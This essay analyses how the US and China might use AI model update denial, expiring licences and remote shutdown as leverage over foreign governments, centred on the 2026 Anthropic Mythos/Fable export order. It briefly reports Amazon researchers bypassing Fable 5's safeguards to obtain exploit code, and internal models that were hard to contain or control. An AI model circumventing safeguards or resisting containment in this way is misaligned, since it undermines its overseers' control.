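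Nvidia had a commercial reason to make this argument, since foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington can stop. A week earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned its executives over possible "tracking and positioning" features in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any such controls. A supplier can therefore face some of the political consequences of a kill switch just because a customer suspects that one exists.

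Nvidia has since accepted more tracking. In 2025 it had contrasted hardware kill switches with optional software that customers control. According to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that companies renting out AI computing from outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software. The affected companies know about the software, but it is no longer optional for them.

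### Licences that expire

An expiring licence combines features of update denial and remote disablement. The licensed software or chip stops working on a set date unless the supplier first sends a renewal, usually a small file with a digital signature that the product can check. Someone can carry the file to a disconnected machine, so the supplier needs no live connection.

A supplier that lets a licence expire is withholding a renewal, much as it might withhold an update, but the customer loses a system that worked the day before, as with remote disablement. The shorter the licence, the more this resembles remote disablement. A one-week licence is almost a kill switch, while a three-year licence gives a ministry time to find a replacement and leaves the supplier without a quick response in a crisis.

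A contract that ends, like Google's for disconnected systems, is weaker than a technical expiry check because it relies on the customer to delete its copies. The buyer of a product with such a check can ask about expiry dates before signing, and a government that fears pressure could insist on a permanent licence or refuse the product.

### How the two powers compare

| | Update denial | Expiring licence | Remote disablement |
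|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually months, as the old model falls behind | On the expiry date | Minutes or hours for a hosted service |
| What the supplier must install beforehand | Nothing | An expiry check in the software or chip | Nothing for a hosted service; a built-in control for a machine abroad |
| Reach over weights already held abroad | None, but it can withhold their successors | Only where the check controls the software or chip | Only where a control exists and a signal can reach it |
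| Collateral harm | Small at first, larger if security fixes also stop | Large at expiry, though users can prepare | Potentially large and immediate |
| Deniability | High | Moderate, since a renewal can be "late" | Low for a whole institution |
| Reversibility | Easy, apart from lost time | Easy before expiry, harder afterwards | Quick to restore, but the interruption has already done harm |

Switching systems off remotely is clearly more powerful when the supplier wants to stop something, such as an enemy's use of a model during a war. Withholding next year's model after the war would do little to make up for failing to stop the one the enemy used during it. The advantage is much smaller in a dispute with an ally, because a shutdown could disrupt hospitals or benefit payments and turn the ally's public against the supplier. The supplier's government may therefore be reluctant to carry out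 the threat, and the ally may guess this. Withholding a new version is far less risky, so that threat is easier to believe even though the ally would lose less.

How far each power reaches also depends on how the customer runs the model. The customers most worried about a kill switch are the most likely to move their models onto their own machines, but those who do this with closed models can still be denied updates.

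American law also suits some kinds of denial better than a general shutdown. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export controls fit model weights most cleanly, because the weights are the technology itself. It is much less clear that a foreigner who uses a model on an American server is receiving an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to this kind of remote access. Without such a law, Washington's strongest legal claim may be to control new weights sent to customers abroad, including customers whose running systems it cannot shut down.

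Rozenshtein argues that Congress must set standards and a proper process if Washington is going to switch leading models on and off. Rules for remote disablement could require advance notice, protect hospitals and other essential services, and let a court reverse the decision. Advance notice would have helped Nayara most, as it got its services back within days of going to court. Expiring licences would need minimum terms and a grace period after a missed renewal. Rules for update denial are harder to write, because someone must first decide when a country should have received a model. A supplier state could at least agree to explain long delays and keep supplying security fixes for versions already in use.

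## The case that withholding drives customers away

Leicht's case for lasting influence depends on other countries having no alternatives. Critics of export controls reply that customers start looking for alternatives once a supplier has refused them, or once they fear it might. Woodward and Rogoyski write, "Coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it." If so, a supplier state loses some of its influence each time it uses that influence.

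### How one refusal weakens the next

Suppose losing American models for a year would cost a country $100 million. For $20 million, its government could prepare a backup system that would halve the loss. If officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing access, the backup would save them only $5 million on average, so they won't buy it. If the supplier then cuts them off once, they may raise their estimate to 60 per cent. The backup would now save $30 million on average, so they buy it. Another year-long cutoff would then cost the country only $50 million, so the supplier could demand about half as much as before by threatening one.

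Seeing a neighbour lose access might raise the officials' estimate of the risk just as much. The supplier would not regain its old influence by restoring access, because the government has already paid for the backup and its staff have learned to use it. However, the supplier could have kept its full influence by behaving well enough for officials to put the risk below 40 per cent.

The supplier also loses revenue that would have helped pay for its next model, and some of that money goes to a rival. It loses trust as well. Aaronson (2025) concludes in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* that trying to dominate AI is a poor way to build trust, although she finds that nationalist policies appear to help the countries with the largest technology firms.

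Three economists, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, built a mathematical model of this process. A dominant state threatens to withhold something unless a foreign firm or government makes a concession. The target agrees only if

cost of the concession ≤ value of having access − value of the best alternative

The dominant state gains power by improving its own product or by making the alternatives worse. Other governments can protect themselves in advance by subsidising suppliers at home or restricting the foreign product. China has done this with chips. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Beijing discouraged its AI laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 even though it was better than any Chinese chip they could get.

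In the simplest version of the model, every country cuts itself off completely from the dominant supplier, and all of them end up poorer than if nobody had used coercion. But a country can get much of the protection by cutting back much less, because the supplier's power rises steeply as it nears full control of a product. Clayton and colleagues stress that controlling 85 per cent of a product is very different from controlling 95 per cent, because the extra 10 per cent available elsewhere can be enough for a medium-sized country to hold out.

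The type of equation they use shows how large the difference can be. This example assumes that buyers cut their relative purchases from a supplier by 3 per cent when its relative price rises by 1 per cent, and that the remaining suppliers keep their prices unchanged. A country that loses a supplier with 85 per cent of its spending pays about 2.6 times as much for the same result. If the lost supplier had 95 per cent, the country pays about 4.5 times as much. A dependent state could therefore remove much of Washington's leverage by keeping one usable alternative, long before it could do without American AI.

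*Hosting is not capturing* (2026) points out that a supplier state has good reason to discourage customers from turning elsewhere, because its leverage depends on customers staying concentrated. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, has called digital sovereignty, the push for home-grown AI infrastructure, "backward and counterproductive", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*.

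### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. American law treated strong encryption as a kind of weapon and limited its sale abroad to keep adversaries from communicating in secret. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the controls failed because academic papers and open-source software spread the knowledge anyway, while American industry pressed for change.

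In January 2000 the government gave up most of the controls. The rules announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000) let American companies sell any encryption product to businesses and individuals abroad without a licence, usually after a single technical review. Companies could also sell widely available retail products to foreign governments. The rule in the Federal Register (2000) kept the restrictions on seven countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism, including Iran and North Korea. Later that year the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* further eased sales to the European Union and eight other countries by removing a 30-day wait and the separate treatment of government buyers.

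The case shows that a supplier country's own companies can help end an export control, possibly before many foreign customers have left. It is weaker evidence about leverage, because Washington wanted to keep encryption from its adversaries and was not offering it in return for concessions.

The encryption case is a better guide to open-weight models than to closed ones. A competent programmer anywhere can turn a published encryption method into working software, and anyone can copy a model whose weights are public. But rebuilding the newest closed model from a research paper takes a vast number of chips and people who know how to use them.

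### Satellite navigation

For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal from its GPS satellites less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of being cut off was enough to make others build alternatives. Europe funded Galileo, Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

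Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, is the most useful comparison because most of the governments behind it were American allies. Russia and China would probably have wanted independent navigation for their armed forces whatever Washington did. The European governments paid for Galileo even though GPS was free to use, partly because they feared being denied access and partly because they hoped to benefit European industry.

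However, Europe took well over a decade to bring Galileo into service. GPS remained dominant in the meantime, so an American threat to deny it would have been nearly as serious as before. If substitutes for American AI took as long, several presidents could use the leverage before it faded.

Galileo's users did not give up GPS, since an ordinary phone can use both. The United States kept its users but lost much of its power to threaten them. Countries may respond to update denial in the same way, adding a second AI supplier while still buying from the first. American sales could then stay healthy long after American leverage had shrunk.

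AI substitutes should arrive faster than rivals to GPS did, because usable ones already exist and a customer can often switch by changing software. Matching last year's models also gets easier quickly, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. But the leading AI developers release a new model every few months, so a rival has to keep catching up, whereas GPS changed slowly. The cost of the largest training runs has also grown by a factor of about 3.5 each year since 2020.

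### Predictions after the June 2026 order

The US order of 12 June 2026 barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June. The order resembled a shutdown in some ways, because businesses lost models they were already using. It also resembled update denial, because it did not cover older Claude models and Fable 5 had been public for only three days, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

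Many analysts expected the order to drive customers away. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington wrote that misapplied controls spur foreign competition and that European and Asian customers were now looking for "less erratic sources". His colleague Elly Rostoum argued that allied governments had learned that building on American AI leaves them at Washington's mercy. The Stimson Center thought countries might reject American AI and probably choose Chinese products instead. The Peterson Institute for International Economics, another Washington think tank, warned in the subtitle of its analysis, "Fable of the Mythos Saga", that ad hoc American controls could help China.

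In April, before the order, London's Chatham House made a similar argument about chips. Its *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) linked the growth of national AI projects to American unpredictability and urged like-minded states to diversify their digital infrastructure. In July, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported that the European Union had negotiated for weeks to get Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it days later. It predicted that such disruption would produce new coalitions among countries wanting more control over their technology.

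The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that "it is never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The same article mentions a European "tech sovereignty" initiative, but the EU launched it in early June, before the order, so the order cannot have caused it.

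Graylin and Rosenwasser offer the most specific evidence of customers leaving. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that customers anywhere could download it. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its new model as free of the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026.

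This evidence is weaker than it looks. Leading models take a long time to train, so Z.ai must have begun work on GLM-5.2 well before the order. The order therefore gave Z.ai a sales pitch more than a reason to invest. Most of the growth on OpenRouter probably also came before the order, and low prices could explain it just as well as distrust of Washington could. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they may behave very differently from a finance ministry.

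Some governments moved closer to Washington. Axios reports that 35 countries signed an American-led declaration on AI after the order. Signing a declaration is easy, and some signatories may also be looking for alternatives. Omran Sharaf, a senior official in the United Arab Emirates, said it was "too early to tell" what the order would mean for the spread of American technology. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, predicted that much of the world would prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin". If Clayton and colleagues are right, even such a modest shift could remove a lot of leverage.

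### Leaving one supplier state for another

Lewis doubts that customers leaving American AI will turn to Europe, so he sees China as the only alternative. That makes an American embargo harder to enforce. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to coordinate their restrictions on technology sales to the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) describes how the list of restricted goods kept growing, which made enforcement harder and encouraged supplier countries to defect. China, the other main supplier of AI, is a rival that was never part of the arrangement, and it gains customers when Washington refuses them.

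But a country that switches to Chinese models becomes dependent on Beijing. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable. Customers could keep the weights they already had, but China could deny them updates.

The United States might also restrict this alternative. Woodward and Rogoyski describe reports in July that it was considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. An association representing 179 founders and companies objected, and two days later a group including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta published a defence of open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite.

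### Restraint as a way to keep influence

A supplier state that knows threats drive customers away may make fewer of them. In Clayton and colleagues' model, a dominant state can gain by committing to rules that limit its coercion. Other countries then feel safer relying on it and spend less on alternatives, so it keeps more of its power.

The June order may be an example of this pressure. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere. But the administration lifted it after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards, so officials may simply have got what they wanted.

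Promises of restraint are also hard to believe. Woodward and Rogoyski think AI suppliers face a worse credibility problem than the United States did with GPS, because private companies own the models and answer to shareholders and creditors as well as their government. An administration could bind itself by treaty or statute, giving up some freedom to make threats in order to keep customers dependent. Its remaining influence might last for years if it asked little of them.

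### How long the influence would last

If the exit argument is right, withholding updates works best the first time, and only until customers adopt a good enough substitute. That might take months for office work that an older or open-weight model can do well, but it could take much longer for cyber defence, where the newest closed models still have a clear advantage. The withholding state would lose influence fastest over governments that had already paid to connect a second model to their systems.

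Estimates for chips suggest that denial can hold back even a large and determined target for several years. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. It estimates that strict enforcement of American controls would raise the US advantage in 2027 from six times to twelve. By 2030 the advantage would be seventeen times if China struggled to make its own chips, but only five times if it succeeded. Under a looser policy of making deals with China, the advantage in 2030 would be five times if China struggled and three times if it succeeded.

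In these forecasts, if China succeeds at making chips, the United States would lose more than half of its 2027 advantage in computing power, which is consistent with the exit argument. Yet it would still be further ahead than if it had kept selling to China. Former Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls speed up China's self-reliance, which could make that success more likely. A lead in computing power also doesn't necessarily give the United States leverage, since China could remain far behind and still refuse every American demand.

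The argument that withholding drives customers away would be wrong about AI if governments that had lost access, or watched others lose it, still relied only on American models for important work several years later. It would also be wrong if they added a second supplier but kept making the same concessions to Washington.

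## Do governments control when and where new models are released?

Both sides of the argument about leverage assume that a supplier state can decide who gets a new model and when. Until 2026, this power was mostly theoretical. Between June and October of that year, the US government tried a binding order, a list of approved customers and private requests to developers, and China drafted its own export rules.

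### A rule on weights that Washington never enforced

The Biden administration made the first attempt in January 2025, shortly before it left office. Its AI Diffusion Rule is best known for limiting chip exports, but it also extended export controls to model weights, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Mayer Brown. The rule covered a model's weights but not its use. The Commerce Department, which runs these controls, had long held that using software on a distant server is not an export. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send weights to a data centre in Warsaw, while a customer there could have kept using the same model on a server in Virginia.

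In May 2025 the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department also declined to enforce the rule, so nobody found out how dependent states would have responded to a licensing system for models.

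### A voluntary review before release

Officials grew more worried after Anthropic warned in spring 2026 that its Mythos model could find software flaws that hackers might use against important networks. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Washington in April and "got everyone really worried", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

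On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a review with three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber abilities to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
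3. The government and the developer together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licences for new models. A draft in May gave the government a much longer review period of 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by the lobbying firm BGR.

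The 30-day period delays everyone outside the US government equally, but the third step, early access for trusted partners, could put foreign customers behind American ones. If trusted partners had a model for 60 days before its general release, an American bank that was a partner would have it two months before a French bank that was not. Trump's order doesn't limit how long this early access can last or specify whether a foreign company or government can be a partner.

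This matches the first stages of the release process that Leicht predicted in *Cut Off*, in which security agencies get access first and trusted American firms next. But on the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced that it was giving more organisations access to Mythos, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Those organisations were in more than 15 countries and included hospitals, power companies and water suppliers.

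### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer networks. Three days later, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company a letter barring it from giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

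It later emerged that the order was a response to research at Amazon, which had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including one from China's Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws. If so, the restriction did little to keep this particular ability from America's adversaries. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order.

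Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, including Claude Opus 4.8, its best model on general sale before Fable 5. The letter therefore combined update denial with the loss of a product already in use, and the effect on each customer depended partly on its settings. Software pinned to Opus 4.8 would have kept working that evening, but software that moved automatically to the newest model could have lost service. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* raised this risk with the law firm's clients.

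Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, described both kinds of harm in its complaint. Its developers included Canadians working from Canada who could not do their jobs once Fable 5 disappeared, which is harm from disablement. Legion also told a court that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained", as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports. This is the harm Leicht expects from denial. Legion had good reason to describe its losses in the strongest terms, because it was asking a judge for an urgent order. It called the damage existential after only eleven days, although Fable 5 had been on sale for just three days and Opus 4.8 was still available.

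The order also hurt American allies. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, lost access to both models while it was evaluating them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss "stunted" the cyber capabilities of allies around the world but does not measure the effect.

The order was a clumsy way to put pressure on foreigners because it also deprived Americans of the models. A government that wanted to use such orders regularly against other countries would have to accept the same damage at home each time or find a better way to separate foreign customers from domestic ones.

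### Letting customers back in by name

Allied governments raised the matter with American officials within days. The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, held a summit in Evian, France. At the opening dinner on 15 June, representatives of some countries discussed wider access to advanced models, mainly with Lutnick. Diplomats told Reuters that selected "trusted partners" might receive the models, and one said these could be companies or whole countries, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. A White House official said only that Trump's team had "an open line of communication with our allies".

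The talks seem to have achieved little. RUSI reports that European leaders later met Trump and the heads of the AI companies at the summit, but that they did not discuss the order and the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which let it provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had far stronger safeguards. The difference makes sense if officials cared most about knowing who the users were, since Mythos 5 had a short list of customers and Fable 5 was for anyone.

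This annex may prove more important than the original ban. On 12 June Washington could stop foreigners from using a model only by causing Anthropic to shut out everyone. Two weeks later it had a list of named institutions, and checking whether a customer is on a list is much easier than checking the nationality of millions of users. Officials could add a foreign bank to such a list, or leave out a foreign ministry, without affecting American users.

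OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same day, but only to about 20 government-approved customers. It had received no public order but limited the release at the administration's request, while objecting that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were choosing companies one at a time with "No law. No process. No oversight."

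The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after it was withdrawn. American organisations that had used Mythos 5 to defend their systems got it back before foreign ones. On 30 June, Anthropic had restored it only to a set of American organisations and was still discussing its international partners with the government.

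### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it needs a licence. According to Lawfare, the department can impose the requirement at once, without publishing a draft rule for comment. The department had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular customers in China, but it had never used one to cover every foreign person.

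Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that goods or technology will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

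Both grounds have weaknesses. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, while the letter applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a Chinese intelligence officer. The statute controls "technology", which it defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify one. Four members of Congress, two from each party, also asked whether the department had skipped a consultation that the statute requires before it controls a new technology. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what would lead the department to restore access and who would decide, which foreign governments would also have wanted to know.

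The largest legal question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. When a customer in Toronto sends a question to a server in Virginia, the answer crosses the border but the model's weights stay in Virginia. The law also recognises a "deemed export", in which someone inside the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner. A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that even if the models are controlled technology, neither the statute nor the regulations establish that access to them is an export. Opinions the department issued to companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 support this view. They advised that remote use of software, without a transfer of technology or source code, was not an export, and they were still on the department's website in June 2026. The bill on remote access that the House of Representatives passed in January would also be unnecessary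 if the department already had power over such access.

The government has a better argument about the model's outputs. Working code for breaking into a computer network could help a hostile intelligence service wherever the model's weights are stored. Mayer Brown thinks the department may have been trying to control such outputs, and it accepts that the public record gives some factual basis for the department's fear of foreign intelligence services. But this argument would support a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued.

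No court has decided the question. Legion sued the government in Washington on 23 June, in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, arguing that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other laws allow. It dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. This could happen again if a government withholds a model for two or three weeks and then relents, because the customers with the best case may have no reason to continue before a judge can rule.

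A defeat in court might also have changed less than it seems, because most of what Washington did in 2026 had no legal force. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to. Anthropic had reportedly refused requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and the binding letter followed. Other developers could see what might happen if they refused. They also have commercial reasons to cooperate, since helping the government early may win them more government contracts. Bove adds that open hostility from the administration could have obstructed Anthropic's public share offering, which took place in November.

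### A list of partners that nobody could see

During the summer the government took more control over who gets models first. Anthropic and OpenAI had run their own programmes for trusted users, Glasswing and Daybreak respectively. On 17 July CNBC reported that the companies now needed government approval for the partners in both, under a new programme named Gold Eagle. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Quartz (2026) describes Gold Eagle as a central body with authority over which partners get new models.

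The administration completed the wider framework by early August and kept it private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of its contents. During the 30-day review, developers must limit their employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, so no single office decides.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that companies outside the process and American allies would have to guess how the framework worked, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that membership had by then become one of the most desirable things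 in corporate America, yet people outside the administration were confused about how the programme worked.

This secrecy lets officials leave out a foreign company without giving a reason, and the company may never learn whether they objected to its country, its security or its line of business. But the secrecy is a drawback in bargaining, because Washington would have to tell at least the target government what it wants in exchange for a place on the list.

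The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the classified threshold in Trump's order. The EU's powers help its officials examine models offered in Europe, but they would not help a European bank get a model that Washington had told a company to withhold.

### The British testing dispute

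Britain had unusually good access to new American models. According to Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's launch. On 25 September news organisations reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American agencies had reviewed them.

The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before OpenAI and Anthropic shared their models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle. Stan (2026) quotes a blunter justification, "Because they're American companies", in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

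Getting a model first makes sense for defense, since American agencies could repair their own systems before anyone else learns what the model can do. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software, so they stay exposed for longer if American agencies repair a flaw privately before telling the British.

It is unclear how much of the delay Washington caused. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had twice in a month declined to submit a model to the institute. The company might have been following a government request both times, or it might have had its own reasons for one of the refusals.

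The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that developers could again share models with the institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes this as a softer stance on international safety work and mentions no British concession in return. The dispute was public for just over two weeks and concerned only early testing. British companies could still buy the models once they were on general sale.

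This case is still useful for studying leverage. Britain is a close ally that depends heavily on American models, so Drezner's theory suggests it would probably give way under pressure. The request also had very little downside for the United States. Yet there is no public sign that American officials used these conditions to ask for anything.

Political control over American AI testing may be growing. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were answering informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. If political advisers can influence when a test finishes, foreign governments will find it harder to tell whether a release was delayed for safety or diplomatic reasons.

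### China's draft list

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

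The Chinese draft and the American letter of 12 June therefore treat hosted models in opposite ways. Lutnick required a licence even for a foreigner who only sent questions to a server in the United States. Under the Chinese draft, a customer in Jakarta could freely use a restricted model running in China, but a Chinese company would need a licence to install the same model in a Jakarta data centre. Customers who follow the usual advice to run models on local machines would be most exposed to a refusal from Beijing. Those who stay on Chinese servers would avoid the licence but could lose the service at any time.

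The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, so existing Chinese open-weight models would stay available to download. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure. Even a simplified procedure implies that officials can refuse a license, so Beijing might gain the power to block each future release. This would be a legal basis for denying updates, though nobody yet knows how officials would use it.

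The plan may affect companies before it becomes final. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, also from October, reports that exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. Registration is a weaker control than licensing, but through it the government learns which foreign customers are about to receive a model.

### Models that developers hold back themselves

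AI companies staged releases long before governments became involved. In 2019 OpenAI released successively larger versions of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the model for propaganda. The two-month delay with Mythos in spring 2026, which Leicht treats as an early sign of a permanent divide, also began with a company's decision.

By late 2026 the companies were holding back much more. On 24 November Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release their strongest models safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not in itself make it safe, and said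 it might slow down or hold back.

A delay affects customers abroad in the same way whether a company or a government causes it, but the cause affects how much leverage the government has. The US government can offer a foreign government early access only to a model that the developer is willing to supply. If Anthropic thinks a model is too dangerous to release, the State Department can't offer access to it. Trump's executive order doesn't give officials the power to order a release, and every American government action on model releases in 2026 either delayed a model or let a company release one it already wanted to sell.

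The US government can stop or slow a release, and it increasingly influences who gets access first, but companies still decide whether to release a model at all. Anthropic had already put Fable 5 on sale worldwide and objected when it had to stop, so it would clearly have kept selling the model if the government had not intervened. The government's effect on GPT-5.6 is less clear. OpenAI said it was limiting the release at the government's request, but it also cited its own uncertainty about what the model could do in combination with other tools. It would probably have released the model in stages anyway, though perhaps not to a list that officials had approved. Companies were also withholding models in November, which appears to have been mainly their own decision.

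### Did anyone ask a foreign government for something?

The concessions Washington won in June came from Anthropic, not from foreign governments. The company agreed to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with testing, quickly report serious ways around its safeguards, and set aside computing power for government research. It also trained a new safety filter for Fable 5. The filter stops more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique that Amazon found, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Users in Lyon and Osaka got back a slightly more restrictive product because of negotiations in which their governments had no part, although nobody seems to have intended this as a way of steering another country's policy.

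No comparable demand on a foreign government has become public. Allies asked for access at the G7 summit, and no report mentions anything being asked of them in return. The European Union lost its offer of Mythos in June because of a worldwide order that was not aimed at Europe. There is no evidence that Washington made access depend on signing the American-led declaration on AI that 35 countries signed after the order, though those countries might have hoped for better treatment. In Winter-Levy's terms, American officials followed a strategy of control. They wanted to keep dangerous abilities from adversaries and to protect their own systems first.

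Private bargaining could have escaped notice, because the framework is secret and a government that made a concession would have little reason to publicize it. Still, the disputes that became public ended quickly, and the stated reasons were new safeguards in Anthropic's case and a change of American policy in Britain's, not foreign concessions. The events of 2026 are good evidence that the US government can delay a model's release abroad and that developers will comply. But no foreign government is known to have changed a policy to get a model back or to get one sooner, so these events are not evidence that the delays give the US leverage.

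## What a country loses when it is held to an old model

How much a government would concede to keep getting new models depends on what it would lose without them. The loss is absolute if its systems work worse than before, and relative if they work as well as before but rivals or attackers have better ones. A land registry that uses a model to summarise deeds has no competitors, so its relative loss is small. A bank's security team loses more, because attackers may have newer models.

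### How an unchanged model loses value

A model's built-in knowledge ends when its training does. One trained in 2026 will still apply 2026 tax rates in 2028 unless someone gives it the new ones. This is usually easy to fix, because staff can attach the current rules to each question or connect the model to a search engine. It is harder when the model needs extensive training on something new, such as a programming language released after its original training.

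People also keep finding ways around a model's safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Anthropic then trained a filter, and a customer who couldn't get it would have kept a model with a known flaw. This is an absolute loss, because the system becomes riskier to run even though its answers are the same.

Makers of databases, browsers and office programs also change how other programs connect to them, and an old model may keep using a method that no longer works. Engineers can usually write code to translate between the two, so the customer is more likely to face a rising maintenance bill than a sudden failure.

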